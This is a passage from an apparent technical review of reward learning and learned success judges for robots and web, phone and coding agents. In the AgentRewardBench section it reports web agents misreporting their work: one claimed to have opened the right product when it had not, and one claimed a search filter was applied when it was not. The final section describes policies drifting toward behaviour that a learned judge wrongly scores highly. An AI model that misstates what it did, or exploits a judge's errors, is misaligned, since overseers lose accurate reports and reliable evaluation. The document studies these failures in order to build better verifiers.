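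A model can also score well relative to others and still complete few tasks. MolmoAct2 did best of the five vision-language-action models in all six task categories. Its expected score against a hypothetical average system, based on progress rather than preferences and counting a tie as half a win, was between 58% and 77%. Yet it completed only 6% to 13% of the tasks, depending on the category.

Nguyen and colleagues then split the sites at random into two halves and ranked the policies in each half. For two of the robots, the two rankings put about 85% of the pairs of policies in the same order. For a third, a low-cost arm called SO-101, the figure was 59%, not much better than the 50% expected by chance.

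They also drew random subsets of the comparisons and checked how well each reproduced the full ranking. On average, it took about 1,100 comparisons to put 90% of the pairs of policies in the same order as the full ranking, and about 4,750 to reach 95%. The second figure is less informative than it looks, because a subset of that size contains 83% of the comparisons behind the full ranking. Prioritizing pairs whose order was still uncertain gave 90% agreement after 400 to 500 comparisons, about half as many as choosing pairs at random required.

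## Inferring a reward from demonstrations and language

Judging every rollout takes people a lot of time, but the demonstrations they have already recorded contain evidence of what they want. An operator who carries a mug around a laptop, when a straight line would be shorter, probably wants to protect the laptop. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from such evidence, which can then score new trajectories or train a policy. A single reward $R(\tau, \ell)$ that scores a trajectory $\tau$ against a language instruction $\ell$ can cover many tasks.

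### Fitting a reward to the expert's choices

A common approach assumes that the expert usually chooses good trajectories but sometimes chooses worse ones:

$$p(\tau \mid \ell) = \frac{\exp R(\tau, \ell)}{\sum_{\tau'} \exp R(\tau', \ell)}$$

A trajectory that scores one point more than another is $e$ (about 2.7) times as likely. Training adjusts the reward to make the recorded demonstrations as probable as possible. The denominator sums over every trajectory the expert could have taken, so giving them all a high score doesn't help.

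If $R$ adds up a reward $r_\theta$ for each step, training changes the parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\sum_{s,a} \big(\rho_{\text{expert}}(s,a) - \rho_\theta(s,a)\big)\, \nabla_\theta\, r_\theta(s,a,\ell).$$

Here $\rho_{\text{expert}}(s,a)$ is how often the expert takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\rho_\theta(s,a)$ is how often an agent that pursues the current reward would do so. The reward rises for actions the expert takes more often than this agent in a given situation, and falls for those it takes less often. Finding $\rho_\theta$ takes the most computation, because it means solving a reinforcement learning problem after every change to the reward.

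### Why the answer is not unique

The original form of IRL requires only a reward under which the expert's behaviour is optimal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that a constant reward always qualifies, since it makes all behaviour equally good. The exponential model rules out a constant reward unless the expert acts at random, but many other rewards remain possible. Two rewards fit equally well if their scores differ by the same constant on every possible trajectory in the recorded scenes, even if they score trajectories in other scenes completely differently.

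Suppose an operator steers a robot arm carrying a cup to a plate. A laptop stands to the left of the direct route and a vase to the right. The arm can go left, straight or right, which puts it 1, 2 or 3 units from the laptop and 3, 2 or 1 units from the vase. The operator takes the right-hand route and says "stay away".

| Candidate reward | Score: left, straight, right | Probability of the operator's route | Fits "stay away" |
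|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the laptop | 1, 2, 3 | 67% | Yes |
| Far from the vase | 3, 2, 1 | 9% | Yes |
| Close to the laptop | −1, −2, −3 | 9% | No |
| Close to the vase | −3, −2, −1 | 67% | No |

The demonstration counts against "far from the vase" and "close to the laptop", but it can't distinguish "far from the laptop" from "close to the vase". The scores of these last two differ by exactly 4 on every route, so more demonstrations in this scene wouldn't help. The sentence rules out both rewards for being close but doesn't specify which object to avoid. Only "far from the laptop" fits both the demonstration and the sentence. If all four candidates were initially equally plausible, its probability is now 88%, and three demonstrations of the same route would raise it to 99.8%.

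Moving the vase next to the laptop and recording another demonstration would also separate the two remaining rewards, though it takes more work than saying "from the laptop". In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved more generally that demonstrations of the same reward in sufficiently different environments determine it up to a constant, if the expert chooses with some randomness, as in the exponential model.

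Demonstrations and sentences can also complement each other without a reward. Yu and Mooney (2022), in *Using Both Demonstrations and Language Instructions to Efficiently Learn Robotic Tasks*, trained a policy that receives a demonstration and a sentence for each new task. Suppose the demonstration shows a cup going into a red container at the front left, and the containers have since moved. The robot then needs the sentence to know whether to look for the red, front or left container. If the sentence names an unfamiliar object, the demonstration shows what it looks like. On unfamiliar simulated tasks, the policy succeeded 25.8% of the time with both, compared with 20.8% for a policy given only the demonstration and 17.1% for one given only the sentence. The demonstration-only policy needed about 50 more demonstrations of each task to match the policy given both. All of these rates are low,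 since a robot that handled objects perfectly but chose the object and container at random would succeed 16.7% of the time.

### Using language to find what matters

A neural network can represent far more than four rewards, including some that depend on accidents of the recordings. For example, it might learn that the operator likes curved paths. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, use language to tell the learner which parts of the state matter. Their robot arm carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person, and 19 numbers describe the state, including the position of the gripper and of each object. The method has three steps:

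1. If the instruction is vague, a language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and proposes a clearer instruction. "Stay away", paired with a detour around the laptop, becomes "Stay away from the laptop". If several readings fit, the model returns all of them.
2. A language model marks each of the 19 numbers as relevant to the instruction ($m_j = 1$) or irrelevant ($m_j = 0$). These marks are the *mask*.
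3. Training fits the reward to the demonstrations with the exponential model, and adds a penalty if an irrelevant number affects the reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = \mathbb{E} \sum_{s \in \tau} \sum_{j} (1 - m_j)\, \big| r_\theta(s^{(j)}, \ell) - r_\theta(s, \ell) \big|$$

Here $s^{(j)}$ is the state $s$ with random noise added to its $j$-th number. At the table with the vase, the mask would mark the vase's position as irrelevant. Adding noise to that position changes the "close to the vase" reward, which is therefore penalized, but doesn't change the "far from the laptop" reward.

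Hwang and colleagues simulated people with different preferences about five features, such as the distance to the laptop and the orientation of the mug. Each person wanted more of a feature, wanted less of it or didn't care, which gives $3^5 - 1 = 242$ preferences after excluding people who care about none of the features. They tested how often a learned reward picked the better of two new trajectories. Masked IRL did up to 15% better than a method that received the same sentences but used no masks, and that method needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to match it. Deleting the numbers marked irrelevant worked well with perfect masks but poorly with the language model's masks, probably because a wrong deletion removes useful information for good, while Masked IRL's penalty only discourages the reward from using it.

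For vague instructions, the model's proposals included the right reading 76.4% of the time. Clarification made the masks more selective. Of the numbers that the model marked as relevant, 53% really were with vague instructions, 71% after clarification, and 79% with clear instructions. The reward learned with masks and clarified instructions picked the better trajectory 21.4% more often than the reward learned without masks from vague instructions. That comparison is somewhat generous, because the researchers trained on the most accurate of five rounds of clarification.

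Masked IRL also reports a test with 1,200 demonstrations recorded on a real arm, in which each learned reward was used to pick the best trajectory from a test set. Judged by the true preferences, the gap between the chosen trajectory and the best one available was 45% smaller with Masked IRL than with the method without masks. But choosing among existing trajectories is easier than training a policy, which could find movements that the reward scores too highly. The method also relies on a state made of named quantities. A mask would be harder to define for camera images, where no fixed set of pixels represents the laptop.

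### Whether a reward transfers better than a policy

Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) introduced the method without masks in *From Language to Goals*. They were among the first to infer language-conditioned rewards from images with a neural network. They argue that a reward should transfer to new places more easily than a policy. A reward for "go to the fruit bowl" only has to recognise a fruit bowl, whereas a policy has to find a different route in every house.

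They tested this in 76 simulated houses with commands such as "move the cup to the bathroom". To avoid the computationally demanding step in IRL, they gave the training program a complete map of each house, so it could calculate the best behaviour exactly, but the learned reward needs only images and the command. The table gives success rates in per cent. "Exact planning" means that a program with full knowledge of the house found the best behaviour under the reward, and "trial and error" means that an agent had to learn it by ordinary reinforcement learning.

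| Method | Training tasks | New tasks in the same houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 40.3 | 19.6 | 8.5 |
| Inferred reward, exact planning | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| Inferred reward, trial and error | 8.0 | 7.7 | 8.0 |
| Reward fitted to true scores, exact planning | 86.1 | 74.1 | 65.7 |
| Reward fitted to true scores, trial and error | 7.5 | 8.3 | 9.2 |

The inferred reward transferred better than the cloned policy, but only with a planner that had information about the new house. Exploration was much of the difficulty, because even a reward fitted to the true scores failed when the agent learned by trial and error. When the agent also received guidance calculated from the map, the fitted reward reached 57.5% in new houses, but the inferred reward reached only 14.9%.

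Fu and colleagues suggest that the inferred reward is noisy. A planner can ignore small variations because it accounts for the large reward at the goal, while an agent that has never reached the goal may follow them. The agent also often received inferred reward for reaching the destination while still holding the object.

*GRACE* (2025) represents the reward as code instead. A language model writes programs that score demonstrations, and an evolutionary search improves the programs. People can read and correct this kind of reward, just as they can with a success predicate. The reward was also sometimes hard to learn from, until the researchers told the language model to add partial credit for progress.

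### Learning from pictures of the finished task

*Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) introduced AGILE, which learns a reward from examples of finished results rather than whole demonstrations. Its reward model receives an instruction and a picture of a simple grid world and estimates the probability that the picture satisfies the instruction. The positive examples are correct pairs of instructions and pictures from a dataset, and the negative examples are states the agent reached while attempting an instruction. The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever the estimated probability is above 50%.

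As the agent improves, more of its states satisfy the instruction, but training still labels them as failures, so the reward model gets worse, and then so does the agent. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore rank the agent's states by the reward model's score and discard the highest-scoring ones, which are probably successes. Keeping only the lowest-scoring 25% as negative examples worked best.

On instructions such as putting a red circle above a blue square, AGILE succeeded 99.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the best agent trained on a programmed reward. It did equally well on instructions held out of training. "Above" could mean directly above or anywhere higher up, and the researchers arbitrarily chose directly above. AGILE had to infer this from the examples. It succeeded 60% of the time with 8,000 examples and needed more than 100,000 for its best performance.

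The researchers then made red squares immovable, and success on instructions involving them fell from 98% to 52%. Further training with the same reward model raised it to 69.3%, which supports the idea that a reward model can stay useful when the policy it trained no longer works well. In a harder test, the agent had to arrange blocks into shapes, with 390 million correct arrangements in total. People judged 58% of the results correct overall, with 92% correct when the grid held only the four blocks needed and 24% when four others were in the way.

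AGILE performed poorly in Fu and colleagues' houses, with a success rate of 15.1% in new houses. They attribute this to its reliance on trial and error during training. AGILE's reward also depends only on the state, so it can't be used to check a condition such as which side of a divider the robot passed.

### A discriminator as the reward

AGILE adapts generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which a *discriminator* learns to tell recordings of the expert from recordings of the agent. The agent earns a reward when the discriminator mistakes it for the expert. If $D(s)$ is the estimated probability that situation $s$ comes from the expert, the best possible discriminator and the usual reward are

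$$D(s) = \frac{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s) + \rho_\theta(s)}, \qquad r(s) = -\ln\big(1 - D(s)\big),$$

where $\rho_\theta$ now describes the agent in training. If the expert is in a situation nine times as often as the agent, $D$ is 0.9 and the reward is 2.3. If the agent is there nine times as often, the reward is about 0.1. The agent therefore learns to return to situations that are typical of the expert, which behaviour cloning doesn't teach it to do.

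Once the agent behaves exactly like the expert, $D$ is 0.5 everywhere and the reward no longer distinguishes good behaviour from bad. A discriminator may therefore work poorly as a reward elsewhere. When Fu and colleagues trained one with exact planning, it matched their inferred reward on the training tasks but reached only 28.3% in new houses, compared with 36.4% for the inferred reward.

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* used this approach in DeepMind's Playroom. The discriminator received short sequences of images and the setter's instruction, but no actions, because behaviour cloning already covered those. With such detailed input, it could tell people from agents by details irrelevant to the task, for instance by memorising the exact colour of a patch of pixels in one human recording. To prevent this, the team randomly cropped, rotated and distorted the images, and also trained the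 discriminator to match instructions with images. When a discriminator gave low scores to human recordings it hadn't trained on, the agent usually behaved poorly.

People then judged videos of agents that the team had trained in different ways:

| Training | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 20.1 |
| With extra tasks for linking words and images | 37.3 |
| With the discriminator's reward as well | 46.8 |
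| With recorded human requests in half of the practice episodes | 57.0 |

The discriminator's reward added 9.5 points to the gains from cloning and the extra tasks. The last improvement also depends on this reward, because the recorded requests gave the agent sensible tasks to practise while its setter was still learning to produce language. But the discriminator couldn't replace cloning. An agent trained with the discriminator's reward and without cloning didn't improve at all on the simpler task of putting a named object on a bed.

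The researchers also checked whether the reward depended on the instruction. In one episode, an agent put a white robot on a bed as asked, and the reward rose when it found the robot and again when it put the robot down. When the researchers changed the colour in the instruction and scored the same episode again, the reward mostly stayed low. This is encouraging, but it is only one episode. In both versions, the reward was high at the start, because it measures how closely the agent resembles a person, not whether it succeeds, and an agent waiting for an instruction looks much like a person doing the same.

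Other researchers vary the instructions in adversarial training. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals* (Zhou and Small, 2020) generates additional instructions for existing trajectories and outperforms several other methods on the Room-to-Room navigation benchmark. *CounterAlign* (2026) trains two discriminators for vision-language-action models. One compares the expert's actions with the policy's, and the other compares correct examples with examples whose instruction or action has been replaced. When only the instruction differs, the second discriminator can't succeed by looking at the scene alone, so this comparison directly targets the scene shortcut.

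### Many instructions, few examples of each

When a dataset contains many instructions, a learner may see too few examples of each to tell which ones mean the same thing. In *DAIL*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this task ambiguity. They demonstrated it in a small grid with ten destinations, using 1,024 recorded trajectories and between 1 and 512 numbered instructions, each standing for one destination. A standard method did well with fewer than 16 instructions but much worse with hundreds, when each had only a few trajectories. Doubling the network's size didn't solve the problem.

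DAIL predicts the whole probability distribution of the return instead of the average. Suppose an action always yields a return of 0.5 under one instruction, but yields 0 or 1 with equal probability under another. The two distributions are easy to tell apart even though they have the same average. DAIL also trains the network to match each trajectory with its instruction and to reject other instructions.

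In BabyAI, a grid world with about 6,000 tasks, DAIL succeeded on 81.7% of unfamiliar tasks, compared with 72.6% for the same method without the two changes and 74.1% for the best imitation method. With only one of the changes, the method succeeded on 75.1% (predicting distributions) or 77.3% (matching). On navigation instructions that people had written for simulated homes, DAIL reached 56.8%, compared with 52.0% for the best alternative.

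DAIL learns from recordings that already include rewards, so it isn't a form of IRL. It also assumes that each instruction specifies exactly one task. If "put the cup near the plate" could mean either of two cups, the predicted distribution might reflect the ambiguity, but DAIL would still choose the action with the highest average return. It can't find out which cup the speaker wants.

### When the expert makes mistakes

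The exponential model allows for occasional mistakes, but it treats consistent ones as preferences. If an operator always takes an awkward route out of habit, the inferred reward will favour that route.

Xu, Wang and Wu, in *Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem in MiniRTS, a simple strategy game. In the recordings, one person gives commands such as "attack" or "retreat" and another controls the units. Both make poor decisions, and the pairs won only 47.2% of their games against weak opponents. The researchers inferred a reward for following commands from these recordings, combined it with the reward for winning, and trained a policy on both. Their own method, RED, infers no reward. It alternates between practising to win without commands and cloning both the human recordings and its own winning games. The table gives the percentage of games won:

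| Commands during the test | Policy with the inferred reward | RED |
|---|---|---|
| Good commands from a script | 57.3 | 92.6 |
| No commands | 45.6 | 57.8 |
| Random commands | 47.9 | 29.8 |
| Deliberately bad commands | 35.0 | 0.9 |

An obedient policy should win with good commands and lose with bad ones, as RED does. The policy with the inferred reward mostly ignored its commands. When told to build a dragon, it did so 1.8% of the time, compared with 88.8% for RED.

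The researchers suspect that the recordings were too poor and too few for such a complex game. The reward for winning may also have outweighed the inferred reward, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of imperfect experts. But the recordings contained enough information to teach a policy to follow commands, because one trained only to imitate them won 78.7% of its games with good commands and 0.2% with deliberately bad ones.

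## Training models to judge success

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from expert demonstrations. A more direct approach is to collect judgments of recorded attempts and train a model to predict them. This *learned judge* takes the instruction and some video frames, and outputs a yes or no, a grade for the whole attempt, or an estimate of progress at each moment.

### Success as a question about a video

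Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, treated success detection as visual question answering. They started from Flamingo, a vision-language model that could already answer questions about images, and trained it further on eight-frame clips, each paired with a question, such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?", and a yes-or-no answer. The answers came from people who had marked the moment of success in each recording, and a majority vote settled disagreements.

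The same method worked for DeepMind's simulated house, a real robot arm and first-person videos of people. Engineers had usually built a separate model to judge success in each setting, and those models performed poorly on anything new. Flamingo outperformed them when the instruction or camera view was unfamiliar, although judging success in the videos of people remained difficult.

Longer episodes had to be cut into several clips. In the simulated house, an episode counted as a success if the model's answer was yes for any of its clips, so each additional clip added a chance of wrongly accepting a failed episode. If a judge wrongly accepts 5% of clips and its errors are independent, it accepts a failed episode of three clips 14% of the time.

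### Turning successes into failures

Open X-Embodiment contains so few failures that a judge trained only on its demonstrations could match almost every label by always answering "success". In RoboReward, Lee and colleagues create failure examples from these successes in two ways.

The first method keeps the video and swaps the instruction. A vision-language model describes the recording, and a language model proposes other instructions that the same video would satisfy only partly or not at all. If the robot put a pepper in a pot on the stove, "place pepper in the shelf" gets partial credit because the robot did move the pepper, and "clean the pot on the stove" gets none. Only the instruction changes, so the judge has to use it to tell these examples apart.

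The second way is to keep the instruction and cut the video short, so it ends with the pepper still in the air. In both cases another model check rejects examples whose score doesn't fit the video. Scores run from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met), with 4 for an attempt that misses one minor requirement. Lee and colleagues added real failures from RoboArena, converted the evaluators' progress scores to the same scale, and trained two judges on 45,072 examples.

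They then tested 22 models on 2,831 episodes whose scores people had confirmed. The larger RoboReward judge, with eight billion parameters, was off by 0.67 points on average, GPT-5 mini by 0.69 and Gemini 3 Pro by 0.85. No model was best on every dataset. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest error on one laboratory's recordings (0.40) but was off by 1.49 on another's, and the larger RoboReward judge ranked eighth on one of the datasets.

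Training the smaller judge on different mixtures of data shows what the artificial failures contributed:

| Training data | Average error, all test data | Average error, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboArena and unaltered successes | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| The same, plus swapped instructions | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| The same, plus shortened videos | 0.845 | 0.806 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose judge needs the artificial failures, because RoboArena covers only one kind of robot. They may be right, but adding these failures helped only where the test failures were also artificial, and made almost no difference on RoboArena, where the failures are real.

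### Why grades trained policies faster

RoboReward gives grades because of an earlier experiment on three simulated tasks. Lee and colleagues trained judges to predict success, progress on a continuous scale, or progress in five steps, and used each judge's output as the reward for a policy that had already learned from demonstrations. The policy learned nearly as fast with either progress judge as with the simulator's true reward, but much more slowly with the success judge.

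The simulator's true verdict was also yes or no, so the problem was in learning yes-or-no rewards rather than in using them. Lee and colleagues infer that progress is easier to learn than success. A likely reason is that mistakes near the boundary between success and failure distort a graded reward less. If a cup lands slightly too far from the plate, a yes-or-no judge that wrongly accepts it gives the full reward, while a graded judge that gives 5 instead of 4 is off by a quarter of the scale. False acceptances can also outnumber the real successes of a weak policy. If the policy succeeds 5% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures, about two-thirds of the rewards go to failures.

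In the same simulation, more accurate judges produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. Most of these judges were copies of one model saved at different stages of its training, so the correlation is weaker evidence of how well accuracy would predict the usefulness of unrelated models.

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, also found progress the most useful output. They trained one vision-language model in three separate ways: to identify which of two frames is closer to the goal, to place a frame on an 11-step progress scale, and to judge whether the task is complete. All three judges improved policies that had learned by imitation, and the progress judge improved them most. It picked the exact step only 13.9% of the time, compared with 9% for random guessing. But the labels are rough, since a frame 60% of the way through a recording is labeled as 60% done.

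Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, argue for yes-or-no questions when a policy has to learn from scratch. They use the vision-language model unchanged and show it a picture of the finished task for comparison. In a faucet-closing test, the model was right every time with reference pictures and 42% of the time without them. Their method beat RoboReward and Robometer (described below) on 12 simulated tasks. But it also rewards the policy for following a generated video of the task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of yes-or-no questions.

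### Learning from comparisons

It is hard to say how far a failed attempt got, especially if the robot picked up the cup, dropped it and picked it up again. It is easier to say that a successful attempt was better. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, use this to train on failures that nobody has scored. Their loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{progress}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{success}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}}$$

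The progress and success terms work much as in the other judges, with progress in a demonstration rising steadily from 0 to 1. For the preference term, the model watches two videos and predicts which one better satisfies the instruction. The pairs come from three sources:

1. A successful and a failed attempt at the same instruction.
2. Two attempts at different instructions, of which the model receives only one. The video that belongs to the other instruction loses and gets a progress score of zero throughout.
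3. A demonstration and a copy in which part of the video runs backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work.

Every video has eight frames, so the model can't use length as a clue. The full training set has over a million recordings from 21 types of robot. The researchers tested the judge on recordings from scenes it had never met:

| Training | Correlation of progress with time, successful videos | Ranking of failed, partial and successful attempts |
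|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With comparisons and real failures | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The last column is Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for a random one. If there are no ties, 0.31 means the judge puts 66% of pairs in the right order, and 0.64 means 82%. The middle column hardly changes, and a judge that only measured elapsed time would score 1 on it. A judge can therefore score well on successful videos and still be poor at recognising failure.

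On the same ranking test, the two RoboReward judges scored 0.50 and 0.47. Robometer scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data, so both the method and the larger dataset seem to have helped. Liang and colleagues also report that RoboReward often gave its top score to a robot that had picked up the wrong object. Swapped instructions were supposed to prevent this but evidently didn't do so reliably.

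### Small errors, recoveries and unfamiliar robots

A gripper that is a millimetre out of place may look almost the same as one that is about to succeed. In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (June 2026), Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues showed models two frames from simulated kitchen tasks and asked which showed more progress. Gemini 3 was right 54.7% of the time, barely above chance. A much smaller model reached 93.6% after training on a particular policy's successes and failures from the same starting positions. Training on successes alone gave 88.6%, but accuracy fell by 26% on pairs that compared a success with a failure. Sudhakar and colleagues suspect that vision-language models have rarely seen robots fail, because published robot videos mostly show successes.

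These labels are also a little crude. They always mark a frame from a failed attempt as showing less progress than the frame at the same moment in a successful one, even in the first second, before anything has gone wrong.

Other judges have trouble when a robot makes a mistake and then recovers. Reversed video is easy to produce but is an imperfect substitute for footage of mistakes, because a bottle that slips doesn't retrace its path. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents 3,156 recordings of a robot handling parcels and medicine bottles, all ending in success, with the frames marked where something went wrong. During a marked error, the target progress falls as fast as it had been rising, then climbs again towards the end of that stage. If progress had reached 40% at one percentage point per second, an error lasting five seconds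 would bring it down to 35%. The reduction depends on how long a mistake lasts rather than how bad it is, so quickly dropping an object lowers the target less than fumbling it slowly.

Their judge, REMORA, also keeps a memory of earlier frames, because a bottle on its way into the scanner can look much like one on its way out. When two stages remain plausible, their average would be a progress value that fits neither, just as averaging the routes around the vase sent the arm into it, so REMORA picks the plausible value closest to its previous estimate. Its estimates were more accurate than those of an earlier progress model.

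*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) released a judge in October that anyone can download. It takes an instruction, ten frames from the main camera and the last frame from any other cameras, then compares the probabilities of "true" and "false" as its answer. Its balanced accuracy was 95.2% on an SO-101 arm, a type of robot in its training data. On recordings from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, it was 78.2%, slightly below the 79.4% of the same model before any robot training. The robot training therefore helped on the familiar robot but didn't transfer to the unfamiliar recordings.

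### Evaluating robots around the clock

For evaluation, a judge that works in only one place may be enough. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate detector for every task. Someone steers the robot through examples of success and failure for less than ten minutes, which gives about 1,000 images. A small vision-language model learns from these to answer a question such as "Is the drawer open?" A second policy, trained on about 100 demonstrations, puts the objects back after each attempt, and another detector checks that it has done so. Setting up a new task takes one to three hours of a person's time.

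Zhou and colleagues ran six policies on five tasks, with 50 attempts each, and compared the scores with those from evaluations run by people. The correlation averaged 0.942. In one 24-hour run, the system completed about 850 attempts and needed help three times. They estimate that the run took three minutes of human time, while doing the same trials by hand would have taken about 16 hours.

In a close review of 50 attempts, the only errors found were three failures that the detector had marked as successes. The system also can't distinguish a drop in success rate caused by a worse policy from one caused by the robot's condition. After about eight hours, the motors overheated and the success rate of an unchanged policy dropped, so the arm now rests for 20 minutes every six hours.

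### Judges for web and phone agents

Web agents leave a tidier record than robots do, with screenshots, page text, every click, and usually the agent's own reasoning. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 judges against expert labels for 1,302 such recordings. On a sample that two experts labelled, they agreed 89.3% of the time. The best judge, based on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8%, so about three in ten of the attempts it passed were failures.

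Many of the judge's errors came from accepting the agent's account of what it had done. One agent had to open the product in the second row and second column. It opened one in the first row and wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge agreed. Another agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter, then reported that the filter was applied. Judges also missed details. For example, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box, and the agent only put it in the cart.

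Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) designed the Universal Verifier, described in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, to avoid being misled by such stories. It writes a list of criteria from the task alone, before looking at what the agent did. It then finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and gives them more weight than the agent's claims. The table compares it with two older judges. The researchers also ran these judges with the newer model that the Universal Verifier uses. In each cell, the first figure is based on labels from the researchers' colleagues and the second on labels from outside annotators.

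| Judge and underlying model | Failures accepted (%) | Successes rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45 / 60 | 24 / 12 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10 / 28 | 44 / 18 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22 / 40 | 33 / 12 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7 / 26 | 57 / 29 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1 / 8 | 32 / 31 |

The newer model made the old judges accept fewer failures and reject more successes. The Universal Verifier accepted the fewest failures, but it still rejected almost a third of successes. It agreed with the outside annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. When those annotators read its reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly all from success to failure. They may have overlooked something the first time, or the reasoning may have swayed them even though their first verdicts were right.

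Results for phone agents are similar. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 931 recordings and found that a plain judge with 48 screenshots did as well as or better than most elaborate ones. The best combination was right 90.9% of the time, while pairs of annotators agreed on 88.4% before discussing their differences. In the cases that nearly every method got wrong, one underlying model was too strict and another too lenient. When *iOSWorld* (2026) rescored 128 phone recordings with alternative judges, larger models agreed with people no better than smaller ones, and GPT-5.4 was too strict.

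The standard a judge is measured against can also be wrong. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) traced its judge's low precision on desktop tasks to the benchmark's scripts, which had marked valid attempts as failures.

A judge's errors can also change with the agent. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, gave three judges 20 pairs of coding agents, mostly an agent and its successor, and compared their verdicts with the results of running the code's tests. The judges accepted failures more often from more capable agents, presumably because a good agent's wrong answers look more convincing. Suppose two versions of an agent both succeed half the time and the judge recognises 90% of successes. If it accepts 10% of the old version's failures and 20% of the new one's, the measured success rate rises from 50% to 55% although the agent hasn't improved. In eight of the 60 comparisons, the judge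 reported an improvement that the test results couldn't establish. Correcting the judge with labels from the old version raised the average error of a comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

### Whose convention fills the gaps

A better judge will more often be right about matters of fact, such as whether the agent applied a filter. But instructions also leave some things unspecified, and for those a judge can only follow a convention from its labels, its prompt or its earlier training.

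One such gap concerns when the task ends. In the simulated house, Du and colleagues counted an episode as a success if the agent completed the task at any point. Chen requires the result to hold at the end of the attempt. A robot that sets the cup beside the plate and then knocks it away would pass under Du's rule but fail under Chen's.

Researchers also differ on how to treat side effects. If an agent buys extra items along with what the user asked for, Lù and colleagues record the extra purchases separately from success. Rosset and colleagues treat an unrequested purchase, such as a warranty, as a reason to fail the attempt. They also reviewed 30 attempts that AgentRewardBench's experts had labelled successful and found that 8 were failures under their own guidelines. A judge that applied those guidelines perfectly would thus appear to reject about a quarter of that benchmark's successes.

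Rosset and colleagues count a task as done if a reasonable user would consider it done, and they acknowledge that judging this involves guesswork. They assume that users care about their primary intent and forgive small discrepancies, such as $5.95 rounded to $6. In one of their examples, a user asks for a table through the booking site Resy and gets one through OpenTable. They assume that people are flexible about the site unless they say otherwise, though this user arguably did by naming Resy. Without such guidelines, language models tend to be too strict and invent requirements that the task never mentioned.

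What a judge counts as "near" depends on the examples it was trained on. A majority vote among the three people in the shared kitchen, whose limits were 5, 10 and 20 cm, would label every cup within 10 cm a success, and the label wouldn't show that one of them disagreed about cups between 5 and 10 cm away. Artificial failures don't help much, because a shortened video ends with the cup in the air and a swapped instruction asks for something else. Neither gives the judge an example of a cup that someone set down 15 cm from the plate and considered too far away.

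The convention for what counts as success may come from other AI models rather than directly from people. About a fifth of Chen's training episodes got their labels from such models, mainly GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and only where the models agreed with high confidence. In AutoEval, the convention is easy to trace because the people who set up the task chose it. In the comparison trials, for example, a drawer counted as open at 1.5 cm.

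Published accuracy figures mostly leave out the cases where these choices matter. When Chen labelled 200 videos from hobbyists and other robot owners, 65 were too ambiguous to label, and the judge's 93.3% accuracy was measured on the other 135. Lee and colleagues likewise dropped any test example whose score a person wouldn't confirm.

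## Improving a policy against a learned judge

A policy trained by imitation succeeds on some attempts and fails on others. If a learned judge can identify the successful attempts, further training can make them more common without new demonstrations. The same training can also make the judge's errors more common, sometimes while the success rate is rising.

### Filtering, score conditioning and reinforcement learning

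Suppose a policy attempts "put the cup near the plate" 100 times and the judge approves 30 of the attempts. The simplest way to use these verdicts is *filtering*, which discards the other 70 recordings and trains the policy to imitate the 30. This needs only behaviour cloning. But every wrongly approved attempt becomes a demonstration of a mistake, and the policy learns nothing from the discarded ones. Advantage-weighted regression is a softer version that gives better actions more weight. Amin and colleagues consider it close to filtering, because poor actions often end up with almost no weight.

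*Score conditioning* keeps all 100 attempts. During training, the policy receives the judge's score as an extra input. Afterwards, the robot's operator always sets this input to a high score. Failures are useful here because they teach the policy which movements go with a low score.

In *reinforcement learning*, the policy makes new attempts and receives the judge's score as its reward. After many rounds, it can perform better than any of the original recordings. This method also gives the policy the most opportunity to drift towards behaviour that the judge wrongly scores highly, so most methods limit how far the policy can move from its starting point.

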